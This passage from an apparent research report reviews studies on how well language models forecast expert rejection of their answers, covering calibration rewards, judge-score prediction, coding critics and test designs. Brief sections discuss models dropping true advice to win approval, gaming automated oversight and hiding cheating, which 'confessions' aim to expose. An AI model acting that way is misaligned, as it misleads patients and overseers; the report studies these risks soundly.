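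When the models saw only a description, their beliefs about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour better than their self-reports did. When they saw the exact questions, the generic prediction was about as good as the self-reports, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. The 0.35 also has an advantage because averaging several models' predictions cancels some of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over models that read their own history was statistically significant.

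Given only a description, models estimated a rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Self-knowledge can only help a model predict its results if they differ from other models' results. One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy in different exam subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The average of other models' scores correlated 0.83 with a model's own, because the same subjects were hard for all of them. For rule-breaking by agents, however, nearly all the variation was specific to the model.

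Nobody has measured this share for expert rejections, but it may be small for some objections. For instance, several models gave tumour boards more recommendations than the boards wanted, so a model could predict that complaint from what it knows about AI models in general.

### From overconfidence to missed rejections

None of these studies asked a model whether an expert would accept its answer. They measured success on a reference check or predictions of the model's own behaviour. It is tempting to infer that models which overestimate their correctness will also fail to foresee when experts reject their correct answers. That inference depends on five premises:

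1. *Models overestimate how often their answers pass a reference check.* The evidence for this is strong in coding and terminal tasks, where every model tested was overconfident on average before starting work. It is weaker for medicine and law. Kaddour and colleagues warn that overconfidence may look different where success is a matter of judgment.
2. *A model that overestimates its success cannot tell which answers will fail.* This does not follow, because a poorly calibrated forecaster can still rank answers well. Most models in the study by Barkan and colleagues were overconfident and still ranked tasks better than chance. But the AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for models that had just read a finished patch suggest that they had little useful information about which patches would fail.
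3. *A model that cannot tell which answers fail the check cannot tell which correct answers experts will reject.* This is the weakest premise, because the two tasks can require different knowledge. A model might be unable to find a bug but know that a project's maintainers dislike long patches.
4. *A model will expect experts to accept whatever it thinks is correct.* This is plausible but untested. If it is true, even perfect forecasts of correctness would be too optimistic about acceptance. In METR's study, for example, maintainers would have merged far fewer patches than passed the tests. On the other hand, GPT-5 was stricter than physicians when it graded health advice, so models do not always expect too much approval.
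5. *The forecasts models give now show the best they can do.* Searching for bugs changed the estimates, and asking about AI in general removed much of the flattering bias. A prompt that asked what a geriatrician or a maintainer would object to might also change the forecast.

The third premise also fails in the other direction, because a model can know exactly which answers are correct and still be unable to predict rejections among them. Suppose a forecaster recognised all eight of GPT-5.5 Instant's inaccurate answers about depression but gave the 82 accurate ones the same low risk. The psychiatrists found 19 of the 90 answers unacceptable, including those eight. The forecaster would rank the eight above every acceptable answer and tie on the other 11, which count half:

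(8 + 11 × 0.5) / 19 ≈ 0.71

An AUC of 0.71 looks respectable, but among the 82 accurate answers it would be only 0.5.

The inference is most convincing for hidden errors. An agent that overlooks the missing field in the library catalogue will probably fail to predict that a maintainer will reject the patch because of it, even if the project's tests never check that field. For an unfit answer, such as a second blood-pressure drug for a patient who keeps falling, the model may be right to be confident that the advice follows the guideline, but that confidence does not show whether it could predict the physician's objection.

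## Training models to predict how they will be judged

Researchers can train a model to forecast better by rewarding good forecasts. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a question with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is the same whether the model was confident or guessing, so it does not discourage overconfidence.

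### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a forecast to the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward subtracts the squared error of the forecast, which is the Brier score for that answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

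Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model gets its highest average reward, p², by stating exactly p. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties don't ensure this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest forecast of 50% would get −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a forecast of 0% would get 0.

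Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate.

| | Rewarded for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
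| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. But it trains the model to predict whether its answer matches a known correct answer. Every correct answer counts as a 1, whether or not an expert would use it, so even perfect RLCR forecasts would not show which correct answers experts would reject.

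Training a model to predict rejection requires a target that includes someone's opinion. If the reward also depends on approval, the model can raise it by pleasing the judge, without answering or forecasting more accurately. It couldn't do this if the target were truth alone.

### Five scores from a judge

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, made this change of target. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, trains a model to predict the scores another language model will give its answers to open-ended requests. It has two phases:

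1. The model answers a request and then predicts five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the answer on the same five qualities without seeing the predictions. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and accurate predictions.
2. The researchers take up to 400 of these answers and replace the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores. They then train the model to write those scores. This phase corrects only the score tokens, the pieces of text that contain the five numbers, and ignores the wording of the answer.

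The second phase gives the model more information than the first, because five corrected scores show where its predictions went wrong, while a single reward indicates that something about its attempt was good or bad. The researchers pick the answers so that very high and very low scores are well represented. Otherwise, the model would mostly practise predicting middling scores. The two phases alternate 15 times, and each round uses the same 160 requests.

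The reward in the first phase is:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × prediction

Quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. Complexity and verbosity don't count towards quality, because a more complex or longer answer is not always better. Prediction is (1 − average error / 9)², where the average error covers all five scores. An attempt without five readable scores receives −1, however good the answer is.

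In one published example, a user asked why the browser in Anki, a flashcard program, kept closing. Anki's browser is a window for looking through cards, but the untrained model suggested clearing cookies and disabling extensions, as if it were a web browser. The trained model gave a more relevant but still mediocre list of steps.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
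|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's prediction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge's scores | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Trained model's prediction | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge's scores | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The untrained model's errors are 6, 6, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 2.8, so its prediction term is (1 − 2.8/9)² ≈ 0.47. Its quality is 12/27 ≈ 0.44. The reward would be:

0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.47 ≈ 0.45

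The trained model's average error is 0.8, which gives a prediction term of 0.83, and its quality is 17/27 ≈ 0.63, so its reward would be about 0.69. If the untrained model had given the same poor answer but predicted the judge's scores perfectly, its reward would have been 0.61. The formula therefore rewards a model for accurately predicting low scores for a bad answer, though it gives a higher reward for a better answer.

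This reward does not encourage a model to express uncertainty. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give an answer 2 or 8 on every quality. Predicting 5 is always three points off and earns a prediction term of 0.44, while predicting 8 is right half the time and earns 0.56 on average. The squaring keeps the model from always predicting middling scores, but it also rewards guessing one of the two scores where RLCR would reward a stated 50%. If three physicians in ten would refuse a treatment, RLCR's Brier penalty could train a model to output 30%, but this format has no way to express that probability.

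### Before and after 160 examples

Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the average prediction term, which measures how close the predicted scores are to the judge's. They call it calibration, but that word has a different meaning in this report, so the measure is called the prediction score below. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small 2025 model. "Reinforcement only" is a version of RLCR adapted to the judge's scores. It used only the first phase, on about 5,000 requests.

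| Benchmark | Prediction score, untrained | Reinforcement only | Both phases, 160 requests | Answer quality, untrained | Answer quality, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.704 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 0.560 | 0.567 |

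On Arena-Hard, the improvement corresponds to an average error of roughly 2.0 points instead of 2.5. Answer quality rose most on HelpSteer2, perhaps partly because the training requests came from the same dataset, though from a different part of it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the untrained model's scores that the ability was largely present already and that training only brought it out, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. On HelpSteer2, the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But judges give some scores much more often than others, so always guessing the five most common scores would also beat 50%, and the paper does not report by how much. The untrained model also made the same prediction (8, 8, 8, 2, 2) in both published examples, one for an answer about Anki and the other for an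 answer that wrongly described the AK-47 as having its magazine behind the trigger.

There is better evidence that training taught the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The untrained model predicted middling scores more accurately than extreme ones, while the trained model was about equally accurate across the range. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, started with a lower prediction score on HelpSteer2 and improved more, from 0.501 to 0.749. But each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

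Training also improved the model's predictions for judges it had not trained on. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen's answers, the prediction scores on the four benchmarks ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 before training and from 0.55 to 0.70 afterwards. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 before and from 0.61 to 0.71 after. The model had therefore learned more than patterns specific to GPT-5.4's judgments, although the three judges may well share preferences that physicians, lawyers and engineers do not.

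No expert scored any of the answers, and the requests were general. LLM judges often miss what clinicians object to, so a model could predict GPT-5.4's scores perfectly and still fail to predict the physician's worry about falls. The five scores also don't isolate rejections of correct answers. The judge is instructed to lower the correctness score for missing facts even if nothing in the answer is false, so an answer that is unfit because of an omission would get a low correctness score, just like one with a hidden error.

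### Fitting models to a physician panel

In a Mayo Clinic study, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) tried to align models with physicians. They wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide on their own care. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew, and the question is whether they should take him to hospital. Five physicians answered, and the researchers used their majority view as the standard for three models from 2024.

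| Model | Matched the panel before | Matched after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 | 0 | 0.73 |

The final kappas are about as high as the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.77. The researchers reached them by changing the prompts, not by training the models. They made changes such as adding worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and rewording the question until they could not reduce the number of mismatches any further. They measured the improvement on the same 44 cases and did not test the final prompts on new ones.

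One of the changes shows why new cases matter. A teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with an elbow she broke at school, and she needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, which became whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini now answered no, because a parent had to consent. The new wording points to the issue that decides the case. Someone who knows the panel's answer can write such a hint, but a forecaster can't count on having one for a new case.

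Before the changes, the three models agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.73), and so did the physicians, but the two groups agreed with each other little better than chance. The disagreement between the groups was therefore systematic, so a model could in principle learn to predict it. However, Mugu and colleagues asked the models only for their own answers to the cases, not for predictions of what physicians would say.

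### Critics trained on real merges

Software projects record real verdicts on models' work. Researchers have used these verdicts to train critics, which are models that read another model's work and estimate whether it will succeed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used about 152,000 pieces of work that people had requested from a coding agent. They knew for only 6% of these whether the resulting pull request was merged.

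For 4%, they could also measure code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version. Survival credits each piece of work separately, while a merge gives the same credit to everything in the pull request, including work that somebody later replaced.

Because outcomes were so rare, the team also had o3 label every piece of work for 24 signs of trouble. These included misunderstood requests, too little testing and users asking the agent to undo something. Some critics learned to predict these labels along with the outcome.

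| What the critic learned from | AUC for merges | AUC for code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks graded by tests | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and signs of trouble | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The critics trained on test results could not predict what code people kept. This fits METR's finding that passing tests and satisfying maintainers are different things, but does not clearly demonstrate it, because the same critics also predicted test results poorly (AUC 0.59). The 0.69 also needs some caution, because it comes from a critic that counted only fully surviving code as a success. Two other ways of using the survival data, also combined with the signs of trouble, reached only 0.51 and 0.54.

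Wang and colleagues' best critic for merges did no better than Pansuriya and colleagues' simple predictor, which reached 0.68 using facts such as the length of the description, although the two studies used different projects. The labels are part of the difficulty, since Peralta and colleagues found that maintainers often close requests for reasons unrelated to the code. Wang and colleagues also did not separate working code from broken code, so their critics may have learned to spot failures rather than correct work that people would reject.

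Records of individual decisions might make better training data because they would show what each developer accepts. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* notes that research using such records is scarce, partly because companies' programming tools rarely expose detailed logs of what developers accept.

### Learning how a panel divides

When experts disagree, training a model on the majority's verdict can mislead it, because the label leaves out the disagreement. If seven physicians in ten would accept a treatment, the label is just "accept". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, instead trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how the votes divide. They measured the distance between predicted and actual divisions on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The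 distance ranges from 0, when the two divisions are identical, to a maximum of 1.

| Training | Distance from people's actual votes | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Division of votes | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model better at naming the most popular answer but worse at predicting how many people would choose it. Training on the division of votes improved both. On a dataset of emotions in recorded speech, however, even training on the majority label reduced the distance between the predicted and actual division of votes, from 0.640 to 0.580. Training on the division of votes reduced it to 0.544.

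Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to items on which people disagreed more. The weighting accounts for little of the gain, since the distance on ChaosNLI was already 0.192 without it. The training algorithm rescales rewards among the attempts at each item, which should cancel most of any weight applied equally to all of them.

Training a model to reason towards checkable answers can make it worse at predicting human judgments. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compared DeepSeek's reasoning models from early 2025 with ordinary models built on the same base models. On the items annotators disagreed about most, the reasoning models predicted the split in votes better in only 18% of comparisons. Making them think longer rarely helped. Reasoning itself was probably not the problem, because asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved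 their predictions in 70% of comparisons.

The researchers read a sample of cases on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. A model that makes the same assumption would be badly suited to predicting when physicians will depart from a guideline. However, the annotators in this study were not experts judging professional work, and the models are now outdated. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on such disagreement, describes the evidence on reasoning as mixed.

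Small models trained directly on people's votes often predicted disagreement better than prompted large models. For hate speech, predictions from a small model trained on thousands of labels had a correlation of 0.55 with actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, a task closer to expert review, the small models reached only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model. Thousands of labels may therefore not be enough when the reasons for disagreement are hard to see in the text.

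### Which expert verdicts to buy

Physicians' and lawyers' time is expensive, so a developer has to choose which answers they should review. More verdicts help when a model judge is uncertain because it lacks information about the experts' views, but they do little when it is uncertain because it correctly predicts that the experts are divided. A developer who selects the answers about which the judge is least certain may therefore spend some of the experts' time on reviews that add little.

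*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by treating the judge's forecast as equivalent to a certain number of expert verdicts. Suppose a judge predicts that 80% of physicians would accept an answer, and past results suggest that its forecasts should count as five verdicts. The forecast then counts as four acceptances and one rejection. If two real physicians reject the answer, the estimate falls to 4/7, or 57%. After 50 real verdicts, two more would hardly change the estimate, even if the physicians were evenly split.

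Lail tested this on ChaosNLI with gpt-5.6-terra as the judge, buying extra labels for a tenth of the items.

| Items chosen for extra labels | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Those where the judge probably knew least about people's views | 15.0 |
| Those with the fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Those with the highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing by total uncertainty wasted much of the labelling budget on items where people simply disagreed. But the method barely beat the rule of labelling whatever had the fewest labels. The judge's forecasts were about equally reliable on every item, so the items differed almost only in how many labels they already had. The method might do better with a judge whose forecasts were much more reliable on heart disease than on rare cancers. The labels also came from ordinary annotators, so the gain for expert verdicts is unknown.

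The judge's confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. In a separate test with weighted dice, it rated its confidence at 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and at 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted. Its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

Another approach is to send experts the items on which several models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) does this to decide which categories in a labelling scheme experts should review first. This approach could miss the most useful cases of experts rejecting correct answers, because the models may all overlook the same problem. For example, all four of Afrasyab's model judges approved answers that a clinician rejected.

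### Would such a model tell experts what they want to hear?

A model that learns which claims experts reject may start leaving those claims out, even when they are true. For example, some physicians treating diabetes or heart disease wrongly believed that the guideline did not recommend a particular drug. A model rewarded for those physicians' approval would learn to stop recommending the drug, even though this would make its answers worse for patients.

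Self-Evaluation Elicitation has this problem in its first phase, because 70% of the reward depends on the judge's scores for the answer. The other 30%, which rewards accurate predictions of those scores, can also favour bland answers. Suppose a safe answer reliably gets 7 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the model predicts this exactly. Its reward is 0.7 × 7/9 + 0.3, or 0.84. A bolder answer averages 8 on the same qualities, but its scores are harder to predict and the model is off by 1.5 points on average. Its reward is 0.83, slightly less despite the higher scores.

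Zhang and colleagues raise a related danger, that a model able to anticipate its evaluators could also learn to game automated oversight.

The best reply to the objection is that a developer can train the forecast separately from the answer. The model would still recommend the right drug but add that many physicians are likely to refuse it. OpenAI has tried a similar separation with "confessions", second outputs in which a model reports its own misconduct. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a confession is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing in it counts against the model. A model that admits cheating on a task keeps its reward for the task, so it has less incentive to hide the cheating. Rewarding forecasts the same way would give a model no incentive to change a true answer because it predicts an objection.

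The second phase of Self-Evaluation Elicitation partly tests this idea, because it corrects only the score tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran this phase without the reinforcement learning, so the model was not rewarded for earning high scores from the judge.

| Benchmark | Prediction score, untrained | Prediction score, second phase only | Answer quality, untrained | Answer quality, second phase only |
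|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.642 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.472 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.560 | 0.464 |

On Arena-Hard and WildBench, the second phase alone produced over 90% of the full method's improvement in prediction, so a model can learn much of what a judge prefers without being rewarded for satisfying those preferences. But answer quality fell on three of the four benchmarks. Errors in the answers did not affect the training, but the training changed the same weights that the model uses to write answers.

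The fall in quality may be smaller than it looks. The quality figures include only answers with readable predictions, so training may have changed which answers they include. When GPT-5.4 compared answers directly on these three benchmarks, it preferred those from the model trained only on the second phase to the untrained model's about 47% to 50% of the time, which is close to a tie. If the objection were right, we would also expect the answers to have moved towards the judge's taste, but they didn't. Still, the judge's scores can't show whether the model dropped true statements that the judge disliked, and nobody checked the answers for this.

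Research on confidence in mathematical answers gives more reason to doubt that separating tokens is enough. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training an overconfident model for accuracy and training it for calibration push its weights in opposing directions. This is compatible with the proof behind RLCR, which shows that the best possible model would be both accurate and calibrated but not that training will produce it. Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. They report that models trained with DCPO were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way.

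DCPO and RLCR did less well in a later comparison. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) did not change the main model's training, but trained a small separate network to read its internal state and estimate whether each answer was right. On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO was 5.0 percentage points less accurate than this approach, and RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate. The separate network was also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for DCPO and 0.86 for RLCR.

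The network has its own weights, so training it cannot change what the main model writes. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds to run per answer, but only developers with access to the main model's internal state can use it. Ni and colleagues trained it to predict whether an answer was correct. A developer could instead train it on physicians' verdicts on correct answers, but no study here has tried this, and it might require far more verdicts than physicians have time to give.

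Separate training also does not control how people use the forecast. Wang and colleagues used their critic to choose the best of eight attempts at a coding task. On tasks where some attempts passed the tests and others failed, this raised the success rate from 58% to 74%. A medical product that chose among answers by forecasting physicians' approval would discard the unwelcome drug even though the model had recommended it. The product could instead show the physician the recommendation, warn that colleagues often refuse it, and give the guideline's reasons for it.

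## How to test the ability directly

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a language model to predict which of its own correct answers experts would reject. The closest studies each lack part of this test. Zhang and colleagues had a model predict the scores its own answers would receive, but another language model gave the scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of research papers, some written by people and some by AI models. The study measured the quality of the criticisms but didn't test whether the AI models could predict the scientists' judgments.

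Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) gave people a similar test in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. They asked researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median forecast was 70%, although the survey mentioned that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of papers, and it accepted 25.8% that year. Forecasts of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level a higher forecast did not mean a better chance of acceptance. Nobody had checked whether the papers were correct, so the survey does not separate flawed papers from sound ones that reviewers disliked.

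### Six steps

A direct test of a language model could run as follows:

1. *Collect answers.* Draw questions at random from the everyday work of several hospitals, law firms or software projects, and have the model answer them.
2. *Confirm correctness.* Have people who will not give verdicts check each answer against the guideline, statute or test suite, and set aside those that fail.
3. *Record the forecast.* Tell the model who will review the answer and that it has passed the check. Ask for the likeliest objection and the probability of rejection, and store both before the review.
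4. *Obtain verdicts.* Have at least three experts decide separately whether they would use the answer as it stands, and give their main reason if not. They should not know who or what wrote it, or see the forecast.
5. *Investigate alleged errors.* If an expert calls an answer wrong, have the checkers look again.
6. *Score the forecasts.* Use only the answers confirmed as correct.

The second step needs care because reference checks are sometimes wrong too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the answer key for one set of factual questions rejected 37% to 39% of the answers an audit counted as right. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell correct circuit designs from faulty ones. Six designs had failed their simulations although they worked as specified. Until Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the faults the models seemed to miss.

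The fifth step can introduce a bias. Experts explain their rejections but not their acceptances, so the checkers would find hidden errors mainly among rejected answers. Removing only those answers would make the rejection rate look too low and leave equally faulty answers among the accepted ones. The checkers should examine the accepted answers, or at least a random sample of them, just as closely.

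In the third step, the order in which the model gives its reason and its probability may matter. When Mahmud moved the reason ahead of the verdict, the accuracy of three models rose by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to reason step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite.

But writing out reasons first can also make a model's predictions overconfident. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that models, now outdated, often predicted people's preferences better without this step. Each prediction averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and writing out reasons had narrowed the range of those scores. A forecast of how divided experts will be needs the full range, so researchers should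 use a pilot to try asking for the reasons before and after the forecast, then fix one order before the main test.

The choice of experts affects the rejection rate, as the gap between Afrasyab's two clinicians showed. Researchers could include some expert-written answers to measure how strict a panel is, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Hiding who wrote each answer also matters, because *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that facts about the submitter explained merge decisions better than any other group of features, for both people and AI agents.

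The panel would be the main expense. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed about ten minutes per criticism, and at that rate three verdicts on each of 200 answers would take roughly 95 hours. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared whole pieces of work and justified their choices in writing, which took over an hour per comparison. At that pace, the verdicts would take more than 600 hours. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* suggests a compromise, in which a core group rates most of the answers and other physicians add ratings to selected ones.

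### Why wrong answers must stay out of the score

As the example of the answers about depression showed, a model that only recognises errors can earn a respectable AUC if wrong answers count. The score also depends on how many wrong answers there are. Suppose experts reject 60 of 200 correct answers, and all of another 100 that are wrong. Such a model would reach:

(100 + 60 × 0.5) / 160 ≈ 0.81

With 300 wrong answers, the AUC would reach 0.92, so a model that made more mistakes could look like a better forecaster. Among the correct answers alone, the AUC would still be 0.5.

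A model may still find imaginary errors when the test includes only correct answers. The models in Mahmud's study wrongly rejected 325 correct designs and missed only 59 faults. The false rejection rate ranged from 2% to 59% across models. Some models misapplied a rule of the programming language, and others invented requirements that were not in the specification. Telling the model that its answer has passed the check should reduce such mistakes. Before doing so, researchers could also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, and then test whether its rejection forecast adds predictive information beyond that estimate.

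### Scoring 200 forecasts

Take the 200 correct answers again, with one verdict on each and 60 rejections, a rate of 30%. A model that gives every answer a 10% risk is far too optimistic. Its Brier score is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25

Stating the true rate of 30% every time gives a better score:

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

Neither forecast identifies any particular answer as risky. Suppose a third forecaster flags 40 answers, and the experts reject 24 of them.

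| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The forecaster's precision, the share of flagged answers that experts rejected, is 24/40, or 60%. Its recall, the share of rejections it flagged, is 24/60, or 40%. Flagging 40 answers at random would have caught about 12 rejections. But experts rejected 36 of the 160 unflagged answers, or 22.5%, so a hospital could not assume that experts would accept an unflagged answer.

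If the forecaster gives flagged answers a 60% risk of rejection and the others 22.5%, its Brier score is 0.19 and its AUC is 0.64. With 200 answers, that AUC has a margin of error of about 0.07. The test would show that the forecaster beats guessing, but could not reliably distinguish it from one with an AUC of 0.70.

### Deriving the noise ceiling

An AUC of 0.64 may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. Suppose a randomly chosen expert has a 10% chance of rejecting each of 100 answers and a 50% chance of rejecting each of another 100. On average, the expert rejects 10 answers from the first group and 50 from the second, again 60 in total.

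The best possible forecaster knows which group each answer belongs to, but nobody can know which of the riskier answers a particular expert will reject. The forecaster ranks a rejected and an accepted answer correctly when the rejected one comes from the riskier group and the accepted one from the safer group, and ties when both come from the same group:

(50 × 90 + 0.5 × (50 × 50 + 10 × 90)) / (60 × 140) ≈ 0.74

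No forecaster could expect a higher score than this against one reviewer. With a majority vote of three, the chance of rejection falls from 10% to 2.8% for the safer answers but stays at 50% for the riskier ones, which raises the highest expected score to 0.80. Even a very large panel would raise it only to 0.83, because the majority would still be equally likely to accept or reject each of the riskier answers.

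Always predicting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.21, and the best possible score against one reviewer is 0.17. The forecaster that flagged 40 answers scored 0.19, so it achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

A majority vote also changes the correct forecast. If 30% of experts would reject an answer, the chance that at least two of three reject it is only about 22%. Researchers must tell the model whether to predict one expert's verdict or the majority's. They could also score the forecast against each expert's verdict separately, which rewards a model for stating 30% and preserves the record of disagreement.

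In a real test nobody knows the true chances, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Lail had 100 people's labels for each item, split them into two halves and measured how far the halves differed. The LLM judge's predictions were off by about three times that difference. A panel of three experts is too small to split this way. Statistical estimates are possible, but they depend heavily on the method, so researchers should report a range. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), for example, could conclude only that at least about a third of the error on one set of emotion labels was unavoidable.

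Having experts judge some answers again a few weeks later would also show how much of their disagreement is chance and how much is a stable difference that a forecaster could learn.

### What to compare the model with

A good score can come from knowledge of the profession, knowledge of the model's own habits, or just an accurate idea of how strict the reviewers are. Four comparisons help separate these explanations.

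| Comparison | If the model does better | If it does no better |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate, stated for every answer | It can tell some risky answers from safe ones | Counting past rejections would serve as well |
| Another model, given the same answer | It may know something about itself that the text does not reveal, or be the stronger forecaster | There is no sign of special self-knowledge |
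| A human colleague of the reviewers | It could help choose which answers a person should check | A colleague's opinion is at least as useful |
| The same model, shown another model's answer | It may have self-knowledge, or its own answers may be easier to judge | General knowledge of what experts accept may explain its score |

The base rate is hard to beat. The NeurIPS authors' average Brier scores were 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, while a forecast of 25% for every paper would have earned a better score of about 0.19. Each institution needs its own base rate. *Merged, Not Measured* looked at fixes by GitHub Copilot that projects had merged or closed without comment. The two groups had similar descriptions and amounts of changed code, but the merged fixes came from projects that had merged 77% of earlier agent requests, compared with 45% for the rejected ones. A model could therefore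 appear to predict maintainers' judgments of individual fixes when it is only predicting which projects merge more requests.

The second model should receive everything the first one does, including any past verdicts. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), training a model on its own results, rather than on other models' results, made it better at predicting which image conditions would hurt its performance most. A different model trained to read the same answers did about as well, so the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge.

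A forecast made before the model writes its answer would be a better test of self-knowledge, because the second model would see only the question. Researchers could ask for one forecast before the answer and another after it.

The human colleague should forecast other experts' verdicts as well as give a personal one. In the two-group example, one expert's verdict predicts another's with an AUC of only 0.60, because both verdicts contain noise. A colleague who could judge each answer's true chance of rejection would reach 0.74. A model that scored 0.64 could therefore beat a colleague's verdict without understanding the profession better than the colleague does.

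Human forecasts may not be good either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts were hardly more confident when their ratings were right than when they were wrong. But when experts predicted experimental results in *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged questions more feasible to predict. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they were very confident.

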